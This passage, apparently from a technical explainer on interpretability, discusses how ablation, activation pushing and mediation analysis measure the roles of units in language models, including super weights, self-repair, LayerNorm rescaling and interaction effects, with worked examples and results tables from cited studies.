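The damaged model still produced words, but mostly common ones. The probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely continuation was "the", at 9.0%.

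A weight is a connection between units, so deleting one weight removed only one neuron's contribution to one entry of the stream. Yu and colleagues did not test removing the whole neuron, but setting it to zero would remove the same contribution along with all its others, so the neuron is very likely indispensable too.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models at the locations Yu and colleagues had published. The last column gives accuracy on a four-choice science test, where guessing scores about 25%.

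| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five further models, removing the two largest weights changed nothing. Subramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose those weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for sudden spikes in the activations. Size is a poor guide, since the 7,000 large weights removed from Llama-7B were harmless, so the five models may still have super weights that a search for activation spikes could find.

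Cui and Wang (2024) also report in *Cherry on Top* that, more generally, a small share of a language model's parameters has a very large influence on performance, while the great majority has hardly any. Each expectation about removal is therefore right for some parts of the same network. A researcher who removes a few hundred randomly chosen parts, one at a time, will probably see graceful degradation and miss the one whose loss reduces the output to gibberish.

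### Pushing a neuron instead of removing it

An ablation compares only two values of a unit, its normal activation and the replacement, so it doesn't show what happens at other values. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) instead added offsets of different sizes to each neuron's normal activation. They use "neuron" to mean an individual number in the output of an attention head.

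To choose the offsets, they ran a model on prompts that contained ten worked examples of a task and on prompts that contained none. The difference in a neuron's average activity between the two gave the natural size of a push. They then estimated the effect of each push as

effect ≈ slope × offset

where the slope is how fast the score for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation starts to move. This shortcut avoids a separate run for every neuron, but it is exact only if the output follows a straight line. Recall the neuron h whose successor computes ReLU(h − 2). At h = 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate predicts no effect from any push, yet raising h to 6 raises the output to 4.

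Real neurons also deviated from the estimate. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, Ernst and colleagues sampled from the 16 neurons predicted to help most in translating English words into French. Some of them lowered the score of the correct French word. The score also rose or fell along a curve as they pushed a neuron harder, and the curve differed from neuron to neuron. When they pushed two neurons in different layers at once, the best result came from pushing each with a different strength.

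These departures matter in practice. On six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B answered 2% correctly without worked examples. Pushing the 64 neurons with the best estimated effects, all scaled by one common factor, raised accuracy to 66%. When Ernst and colleagues re-estimated the effects step by step and let each neuron have its own strength, accuracy reached 89% with 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the model's attention-head neurons.

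Pushing a few neurons was enough to make the model translate. But Ernst and colleagues did not remove those neurons from a model that was already translating from worked examples, so their result doesn't show whether the model relies on them for that task. A neuron can matter when it is pushed but not when it is removed, or the reverse.

### What a null result and a large one leave open

If removing a unit changes nothing, the unit may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or something else may compensate for its loss, as h2 does for h1 in the three-variable example. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, describes a biological example involving two brain structures, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each drive rapid eye movements. An animal that permanently loses either one has only temporary difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones.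 Someone who removed each structure alone and tested the animal only after it had recovered would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to these movements.

The test may also be too coarse to show the full damage. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity more than 4,000-fold, yet it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. Picking the most likely of four answers is much easier for a model than writing text. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice score would have reported moderate damage to a model that could no longer predict ordinary prose.

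A large effect is equally ambiguous. The unit may carry out the behaviour, or it may supply something that nearly every behaviour needs, as a power supply does for a radio. The super weight in Llama-7B is clearly the second kind. Removing it lowered accuracy on all seven tests, and it seems to provide a fixed large value that keeps common words from crowding out meaningful ones. If Yu and colleagues had tested only science questions, the weight would have looked like the place where the model stores scientific knowledge.

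Subramanian and colleagues found another sign that such weights are not where a task is stored. They trained only 4,096 of the weights they had ranked as super weights in OLMo-1B, using the science questions, and accuracy fell to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, though they ran this comparison only once.

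Pushing neurons has the same problem. Ernst and colleagues also used their method to make Google's Gemma 2 model include particular concepts in its answers, pushing 256 neurons for each one. Across 150 concepts, from points of grammar to subject matter, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets of 256. A researcher who studied only one concept would have thought these 81 were part of how the model represents that concept. Their presence in so many sets suggests that they help to express concepts in general.

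The obvious remedy is to test many behaviours and call a unit "specific" only if removing it harms just one of them. It is hard to judge whether this works in a language model, because nobody knows in advance which units are specific.

### Lesions in a machine that engineers understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the method on a machine whose workings are fully known, a simulated MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had worked out from microscope photographs how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, and the simulation is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of the chip. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether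 each game would still start.

Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only one, and by the usual logic of lesion studies they would be "*Donkey Kong* transistors" or "*Space Invaders* transistors".

No transistor in the chip is dedicated to a single game. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and any program may use them. A transistor looks specific to *Donkey Kong* if that game needs its circuit while starting and the other two do not. A fourth game might need it as well, so the label reflects the choice of games more than the transistor's function. The 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect are just as hard to interpret. A commercial chip is unlikely to contain that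 many useless parts, and Jonas and Kording point out that starting three games uses only some of the chip's functions.

Recording activity was misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the chip's known design shows they have no direct role in setting it. A neuroscientist would call these transistors tuned to brightness, just as an interpretability researcher might call a unit a cat neuron.

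Jonas and Kording argue that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been running a single operation over and over. A game needs many operations, so its failure does not show which one is missing. The IOI task is an attempt at this kind of isolation, since its prompts differ in little except the names. But the task still takes several steps, and a drop in the logit difference does not show which one failed.

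A processor is a poor model of a neural network in some respects. Engineers designed it in separate modules, whereas a neuron in a trained network may help represent several unrelated features, which researchers call superposition. These differences mostly make the processor easier to study. Each lesion disabled exactly one transistor, the simulation was exact, and the experimenters could test every part, yet the results still suggested functions that the parts do not have.

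### Silencing part of a brain

Neuroscientists can rarely change one thing at a time, a problem Jonas and Kording did not face. A drug injected into a brain area may spread to neighbouring areas, and a surgical lesion can cut fibres that only pass through. Such interventions are called fat-handed because they affect more than their target.

Experiments on rats and songbirds suggest that even a perfectly confined intervention can mislead. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats that had learned a particular pattern of movement, and an area called Nif in songbirds that had learned a courtship song. Both skills deteriorated badly, which would normally count as evidence that the silenced area produces the skill. But both skills come back on their own after the same areas are permanently destroyed.

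In the birds, Otchy and colleagues traced the discrepancy to HVC, a song control area downstream of Nif. Silencing Nif immediately disturbed HVC and impaired the song. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC and the song both returned to normal within days, which fits the idea that neurons adjust to restore their usual level of activity. HVC can evidently support song without Nif's input, but not immediately after losing it.

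HVC and the song recovered in parallel, which makes a temporary disturbance the more natural explanation, though it is possible in principle that another area learned to perform Nif's function. Ölveczky, who led the work, and Wolff later argued in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018) that the problem is general, and that causal experiments are hard to interpret wherever a function extends over a large network.

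Although the paper calls these effects "off-target", the silencing is not fat-handed in Woodward's sense if it stays within Nif, because the disturbance then reaches HVC through Nif, which condition M4 allows. Since the disturbance travels through the target itself, it can also occur in artificial networks, even when an intervention overwrites exactly one number.

Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(g + h − 6), where g is a signal from elsewhere that varies between 0 and 5 and h is a unit that stays at 6 on every input. In the intact network, the neuron outputs g. Setting h to zero changes the output to ReLU(g − 6), which is 0 for every value of g, so the signal disappears. A researcher might attribute the lost signal to h, even though h carries no information. In this example, h corresponds to Nif and the later neuron to HVC.

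Researchers studying an artificial network can avoid this problem with mean ablation, which neuroscientists usually can't use. It replaces a unit's activity with its average. Here, that keeps h at 6, so the later neuron still works normally, which shows that h carried no information about the input. Mean ablation is less reliable for a unit whose activity varies.

A trained language model also differs from a brain in that it does not heal in the days after an ablation, because its weights normally stay fixed while it runs. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports the view of Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, that temporary and permanent interventions naturally differ because the brain works on several time scales. To repeat the comparison that exposed the problem in songbirds, a researcher would have to retrain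 the damaged network, which might shift the missing unit's function to other units instead of merely restoring the units that its loss had disturbed. Any compensation without retraining has to happen within a single run, through the existing weights.

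## Why do other units seem to compensate when one is removed?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues came across compensation within a single run while tracing the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Ablating the circuit's name mover heads should have removed most of the model's preference for the right name, but several heads in later layers that had contributed little started to copy the name. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers. The circuit's negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, also lowered it less after the ablation.

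GPT-2 small has no component that detects whether the others are working. The later heads performed their usual computations on a residual stream that lacked the name movers' output. So an explanation has to identify ordinary computations that add more to the right answer, or subtract less from it, when an earlier component's output is missing.

### The Hydra effect and a measure of self-repair

A year later, McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in whole attention layers. They gave a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they computed the direct effect on the most likely next token, then measured the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes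 the layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers that rely on it. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller.

To account for the missing loss, McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLPs also had smaller effects after the ablation, including some that had been lowering the answer's score. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit that the name exaggerates, because ablation still lowered the score on average.

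Dropout can't explain the effect, because DeepMind had trained this model without dropout or any similar method.

Both discoveries came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data, and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

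self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the three-variable example at x = 1, ablating h1 removes a direct effect of 1 but leaves the output unchanged, so self-repair is 0 − (−1) = 1, which fully offsets the loss. At x = −1, removing h1's direct effect accounts for the whole output change of +1, so self-repair is 0. For a head that had been raising the logit, negative self-repair means the logit fell by more than the head's direct effect, because later units contributed less without the head.

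The measure covers only a head's direct contribution to the next-token prediction, so it can't show whether anything compensates for the loss of, for example, a duplicate token head.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, and for heads in GPT-2, Llama and other Pythia models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, the logit rose when they ablated a head that had been raising it. They also found a head in Pythia-410M whose large direct effects were not clearly related to the damage from ablating it. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

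### Units that cancel earlier outputs

One mechanism is copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowers the score of whatever token the model is predicting. In the IOI task, that token is usually the name that the name movers have just written into the residual stream, which makes the head one of the negative name movers. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so the head subtracts less and the correct name recovers part of its score, even if no other head copies it.

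Rushing and Nanda found that single MLP neurons do something similar. Suppose a unit P adds x to a token's score, and a later unit N, which takes P's output as input, subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Ablating P removes both amounts, so the score falls by only 0.3x although P's direct effect was x, and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because ablating P stops N from erasing part of P's contribution.

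Researchers tested the idea by ablating a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that MLP compensated most, they picked out the neuron responsible for the largest share of the compensation. Before the ablation, this neuron usually lowered the right token's score, and afterward it lowered the score less. On over 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, a single one of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect.

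Different neurons compensated on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed a little, some up and some down, so a few erasing neurons are only part of the explanation.

N already subtracts 0.7x in the intact run, so P and N together add only 0.3x, and ablating P removes exactly that amount. By contrast, h2 in the three-variable example adds nothing until someone ablates h1, and then it adds 1. Self-repair is positive in both cases, so its value alone doesn't show whether a later unit has stopped subtracting or started adding.

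The backup name movers look more like h2. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early unit writes a signal into the stream indicating that a name should be copied. The first head able to copy one does so and writes a second signal indicating that the name has been copied, which keeps later heads of the same kind inactive. If the first head is removed, the second signal is missing and a later head copies the name. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the same stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to copy names. This test is itself drastic, since it amounts to zero-ablating everything between the two groups of heads.

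Rushing and Nanda also found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when its own output is added to its input, as the hypothesis predicts. But heads that do very basic work, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups at all, which is evidence against the hypothesis. They treat it as speculative.

### The final normalisation

Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation (LayerNorm) and requires no change in any other unit. LayerNorm divides the final residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the divisor shrinks too, so every remaining contribution becomes larger.

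The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. These models run the attention heads and the MLP of each layer side by side, so only the normalisation comes after such a head. Let r be the final stream before the ablation, Δh the change in the head's output, and u the row of the last matrix that belongs to the correct token. The logit is r·u / S before the ablation and (r + Δh)·u / S′ after it, where S′ is the new value of S. Now r·u equals S times the old logit, and Δh·u equals S times the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old S. Putting these into the second expression and subtracting the old logit gives

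change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose a logit is 15, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and ablating the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the lost effect. If the ratio were 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.225, and removing a helpful head would seem to improve the prediction.

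Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it also widens the gap between the correct token's logit and the others. With a factor of 1.02, a gap of 10 grows by 0.2.

Rushing and Nanda think that S usually shrinks because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, especially when the head and many other units predict the same token. They measured S/S′ for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

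By one estimate across several models, rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. This percentage was calculated for each token and capped at 0 and 100, because on many tokens the rescaling exceeded the head's entire direct effect. The figure is meant only as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

### Is the opposition there all along?

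These earlier experiments mostly compared an intact run with an ablated one. With only those two conditions, a later unit that switches on when a signal disappears looks the same as one that always responds in proportion to the signal. In an October 2026 preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu varied the signal's strength to tell the two apart. They argue that later units oppose an important signal all along and that ablation removes this opposition.

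They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They scored the models by a margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. For a neuron that responds differently to the two statements, they define the dose of an intervention as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

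where v is the value they insert, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement the model is reading. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m is 3. When the model reads the true statement, Δ is 1 − 5 = −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 3 / (−4) = −1.5.

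| Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses that difference. Zero ablation does none of these in this example. On the true statement, it pushes the neuron past its usual value for a false statement, and on the false statement, it strengthens the signal for the right answer.

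Inserting the average activation can also miss the neutral point. If another pair of statements gives activations of 4.2 and 3.8, and the dataset average is 3, inserting that average produces a dose of −5 on the first statement. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that mean ablation would give doses as large as 5.1 for real pairs. Copying the value from a random statement gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true. In each case the dose depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt.

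In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a "core" of one or two neurons whose signal mattered most. Reversing the core's signal lowered the margin by 52.7% to 56.6%, although the margin still favored the correct verdict on average. They conclude that the core carries more than half of the effect. But reversing a signal is a larger change than removing it. If the margin changes linearly with the signal, removing the signal would lower the margin by only about half as much.

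They then varied the core's dose and measured the contribution E of later units. To do this, they gave the later unit the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core's signal altered to the same degree there, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it works against it. Between doses of −1 and +1, the results roughly followed a straight line,

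E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the unit's contribution when the core's signal is neutral and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, which raises the score of "false", contributes −0.39 on its own, and its contribution changes by −0.40 per unit of dose. The line therefore gives −0.79 at the normal dose of +1, −0.39 at 0 and +0.01 at −1. The measured values were about −0.76 at +1 and +0.04 at −1. Neutralising the core, which sets the dose to 0, raises this neuron's contribution by about 0.4. That rise might be mistaken for self-repair, but the neuron still counts against the verdict, about half as strongly as before.

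| Model | Neurons in core | Margin lost when core is reversed | Later units tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 |

Counterweights matter much more in Gemma than in Llama. Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core in each model, then set the strongest counterweight to its value from the partner statement. This second step reduced the remaining margin on true statements by 31% in Gemma and by 1.7% in Llama.

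Ahmad and colleagues also used the weights alone to compare what the core writes into the stream with what each later unit reads from it. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't show whether the slope is positive or negative, and it predicts the size of a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the steepness of the slope.

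### How far the evidence supports the straight line

Ahmad and colleagues say that 68 of the 81 later units follow the law, but the test behind this count checks only whether a unit's slope reliably differs from zero, not whether its response is linear. For example, one strong counterweight in Mistral passed even though its line predicted the responses to new doses no better than a constant.

For the units as a group, the line predicted responses to new doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But both new doses lie between doses used in the fit, so any smooth curve would have had a good chance of predicting the responses. A curve through the same three points had only about a sixth of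 the line's squared error. Outside the range from −1 to +1, the responses flatten and the line no longer holds for most units.

Ahmad and colleagues looked only at units whose output clearly raises or lowers words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", and they caution that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection. Nearly all of their evidence also comes from a single task with one-word answers.

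A second test used units that other researchers had chosen, the heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The core was two name movers, and the test measured how the circuit's ten heads in later layers responded. Seven of the ten, including five backup name movers, followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The copy suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times steeper than the next steepest. Two of the other three heads hardly responded.

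The response of the last of the ten heads, another negative name mover, fell and then rose. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the copy suppression head along with the core, this response became linear and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. So even the slope between two heads depends on whether a third can respond.

A straight line also doesn't prove that a unit was active before the intervention. In the three-variable example, with h1 as the core and x = 1 and x = −1 as the pair of inputs, the midpoint of h1 is 0, and at x = 1 the dose λ is the value inserted for h1. h2 is then ReLU(1 − λ), which equals 1 − λ for every dose between −1 and +1. On the partner input h2 stays at 0, so its measured contribution is also 1 − λ. This fits the law exactly, with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −1, so h2 would count as a strong counterweight. Yet h2 contributes nothing at the normal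 dose of +1 and switches on as soon as the core's signal weakens.

Doses above +1 would help distinguish the two cases. Strengthening the core's signal should make a standing opponent subtract more, at least until its response flattens, whereas h2 would stay at zero. Ahmad and colleagues used only doses of +1 or lower. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out units that have almost no effect in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

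The sign of a unit's effect before any intervention is the better evidence for standing opposition. In all four models, the strongest counterweights clearly worked against the right verdict in the intact run. But several counterweights in Llama had intact effects that round to zero, and one in Mistral supported the verdict by about 0.2, and did so more as the core weakened. The claim that opposition is merely released is therefore well supported for the largest counterweights, but not for all 52. The backup name movers' negative slopes don't establish standing opposition either, since a head that starts copying a name when the signal weakens could have the same slope.

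### Thirty per cent or four and a half?

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether rescaling could also explain the counterweights' response, since a change in S alters the effect of everything in the stream. For one counterweight in each of three models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change. That maximum came at a dose of −7, far outside the normal range. At a dose of −1, rescaling explained at most 0.6%. All three neurons also switched from opposition to support, which rescaling cannot cause because it multiplies a contribution by a positive number.

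These results are compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because the two percentages measure different things. Rushing and Nanda compared the effect of rescaling on the whole logit with the direct effect of the ablated head. Ahmad and colleagues compared the effect of rescaling on one later neuron's contribution with the total change in that contribution. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 15, and a neuron contributes −1.42, as Gemma's strongest counterweight does on true statements, rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit but changes the neuron's contribution by only −0.03. At a dose of −1, that neuron's contribution rose by 1.89. Rescaling can therefore account for much of the logit's recovery but almost none of the change in the neuron's contribution.

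The interventions also differed. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text, which tends to shrink the stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with its opposite, which needn't shrink the stream and can enlarge it at high doses. They say their figures don't apply to deletion, and they recommend that researchers who delete units keep S frozen. So by their own account, an ordinary ablation can produce compensation in at least two ways, which undercuts their claim to have found the only explanation of self-repair.

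### Does compensation make the intervention unclean?

Compensation is part of the total effect of ablating a unit. It doesn't make the ablation fat-handed, because the later units and the normalisation change only through the ablated unit.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on what the later units were doing in the intact run. If N always cancels 70% of what P writes, the total effect of 0.3x describes what the network gains from P, and the direct effect of x overstates it. If a later unit contributes nothing until the ablation, as with h2, the direct effect better describes what produced the intact run's output. Researchers can often distinguish the two cases by measuring the later units' contributions both before and after the ablation.

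Partial self-repair may do little harm when the goal is to find circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they rarely look unimportant even when their measured effects are greatly reduced. The risk is greater for borderline heads, and for heads whose loss later units make up completely. A search that removes one head at a time can miss these fully compensated heads, which is a reason to remove several together.

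The inserted value can also cause compensation that no real input would. Rushing and Nanda suspect that many reported cases of self-repair are such side effects, and they advise against zero ablation because it changes the size of the residual stream more than other ablations do. The measured total effect is a real effect of inserting zero, but it may be a poor guide to what the unit does on ordinary text.

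## Does a unit's measured effect depend on what the other units are doing?

When researchers ablate a name mover head in GPT-2 small, every other unit is still processing the normal prompt. They can also run the model on a different prompt and insert the output that the head produced on the normal one. If the head's contribution were fixed, both experiments would change the logit difference by the same amount. For the strongest name mover, however, ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.29, while insertion raises it by 2.58.

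Later units can produce a gap like this by compensating. The gap goes in the other direction when a head has an effect only if other heads perform their own functions.

### Four runs of the same network

Vaidvanathan and colleagues analyse the gap with four runs. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input, M the unit and Y the output, such as the logit difference. M(a) and M(a′) are the unit's activations on the two inputs. The table gives the four runs for the three-variable example, where the unit is h1, the clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0.

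| Run | x | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a): clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y(a′): corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(a, M(a′)): clean, with h1 corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)): corrupted, with h1 restored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Restoring the unit in the corrupted run measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Corrupting the unit in the clean run measures the natural indirect effect:

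NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Both effects are "indirect" because they treat the change of input as the cause and the unit as a step on the way to the output. The difference between them is the interaction effect:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction term, INT, is zero when the unit changes the output by the same amount no matter which input the other units are processing.

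The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), measures what the bypass does. It gives the clean input to everything except the unit, which keeps its corrupted value. This is a direct effect of the input, not the direct effect of a unit that McGrath and colleagues measured. Adding the three terms gives the total effect of changing the input, because the two mixed runs cancel:

PIE + PDE + INT = Y(a) − Y(a′)

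In the three-variable example, changing h1 alone raises the output by 1 (PIE = 1), and so does changing everything except h1 (PDE = 1). Changing both together still raises it by only 1, which is the total effect. INT corrects for this overlap and equals 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, while NIE is 0.

Epidemiologists developed these terms for questions about health. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* uses them to study whether smoking causes strokes by widening the venules, which are small veins. This effect is pure mediation if wide venules cause strokes even in people who don't smoke, and mediated interaction, the same quantity as INT, if they cause strokes only in smokers.

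The names vary between papers. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the quantity that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call PIE, while *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* speaks of a "pure" and a "total" natural indirect effect. "Pure" means only that the other units are processing whichever input the researcher has labelled corrupted. If the researcher swaps the labels and calls x = 0 the clean input, the two indirect effects exchange values and change sign, while INT stays the same.

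### Why every unit in a transformer has a bypass

An interaction can arise when some information bypasses the unit and a later computation combines it with the unit's output. The residual stream ensures that information can bypass any head or MLP, because each one only adds its output to a sum that also carries everything else to later layers.

The head and its bypass also take input from the same earlier stream. In the causal literature, a variable that feeds both the route under study and a route around it is called a "recanting witness". In a drug trial, such a variable can make the effect of a single route impossible to work out, because nobody can give one part of a patient's body the drug and another part the placebo. In a network, a researcher can do the equivalent by giving the head its value from one prompt and running everything else on the other. The researcher can therefore run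 all four combinations, but the results still don't determine a single number for the head's own effect.

### When the interaction is small

Later layers receive only the sum z of the unit's and the bypass's contributions, so the output is a function Ψ(z). Suppose Ψ(z) = z², a simple curved case, and z is 1 on the corrupted input. If the clean input raises each contribution by 1, the output is 1 in the corrupted run, 4 in each mixed run and 9 in the clean run. PIE is then 4 − 1 = 3, NIE is 9 − 4 = 5, and INT is 2.

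If the clean input raises each part by only 0.1, PIE is 0.21, NIE is 0.23 and INT is 0.02. The interaction has fallen from two-thirds of PIE to less than a tenth.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C

Here δ_M is the change in the unit's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in what the bypass carries, and the double bars denote the size of each change. C is the greatest curvature of Ψ (its largest second derivative in any direction) over the region between the four runs. For z² the curvature is 2 everywhere, so the bound is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, which equals the interaction in the first calculation. If Ψ is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), it has no curvature, so INT is zero however far apart the inputs are.

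They also moved the patched activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the curvature stays about the same. But a unit's effect usually shrinks along with the patch, so a weaker patch alone doesn't make the interaction smaller relative to that effect. For that, the bypass also has to change less, which requires a more similar pair of inputs.

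The bound assumes that Ψ is smooth, which is true of the functions in GPT-2 but not of a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. In the three-variable example, replacing x = 1 with x = 0.01 gives a PIE of 0.01 and an INT of −0.01. The interaction still cancels the whole effect, and moving the two inputs even closer together would not change this.

### Close prompts and what they hide

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2, several years before anyone measured INT in language models. They scored bias by dividing the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation by that of the stereotypical one. In their example, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1.

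To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the model is so non-linear. They showed that the sum is exact if a head's indirect effect is the same under either pronoun, that is, if INT is zero.

They then checked the assumption by comparing the two versions of the effect for every head on every sentence. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, passed through zero and explained 78% of the variation, so on average a head's effect hardly depended on the pronoun. The unexplained 22% suggests that some heads interacted with the rest of the model on individual sentences, in directions that largely cancelled. The results for single neurons were very different from those for heads. In GPT-2 small, the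 neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all of them changed together.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues say the heads barely interact because the prompt changed only slightly. To see how far this extends, they ranked all of a model's attention heads by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
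| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
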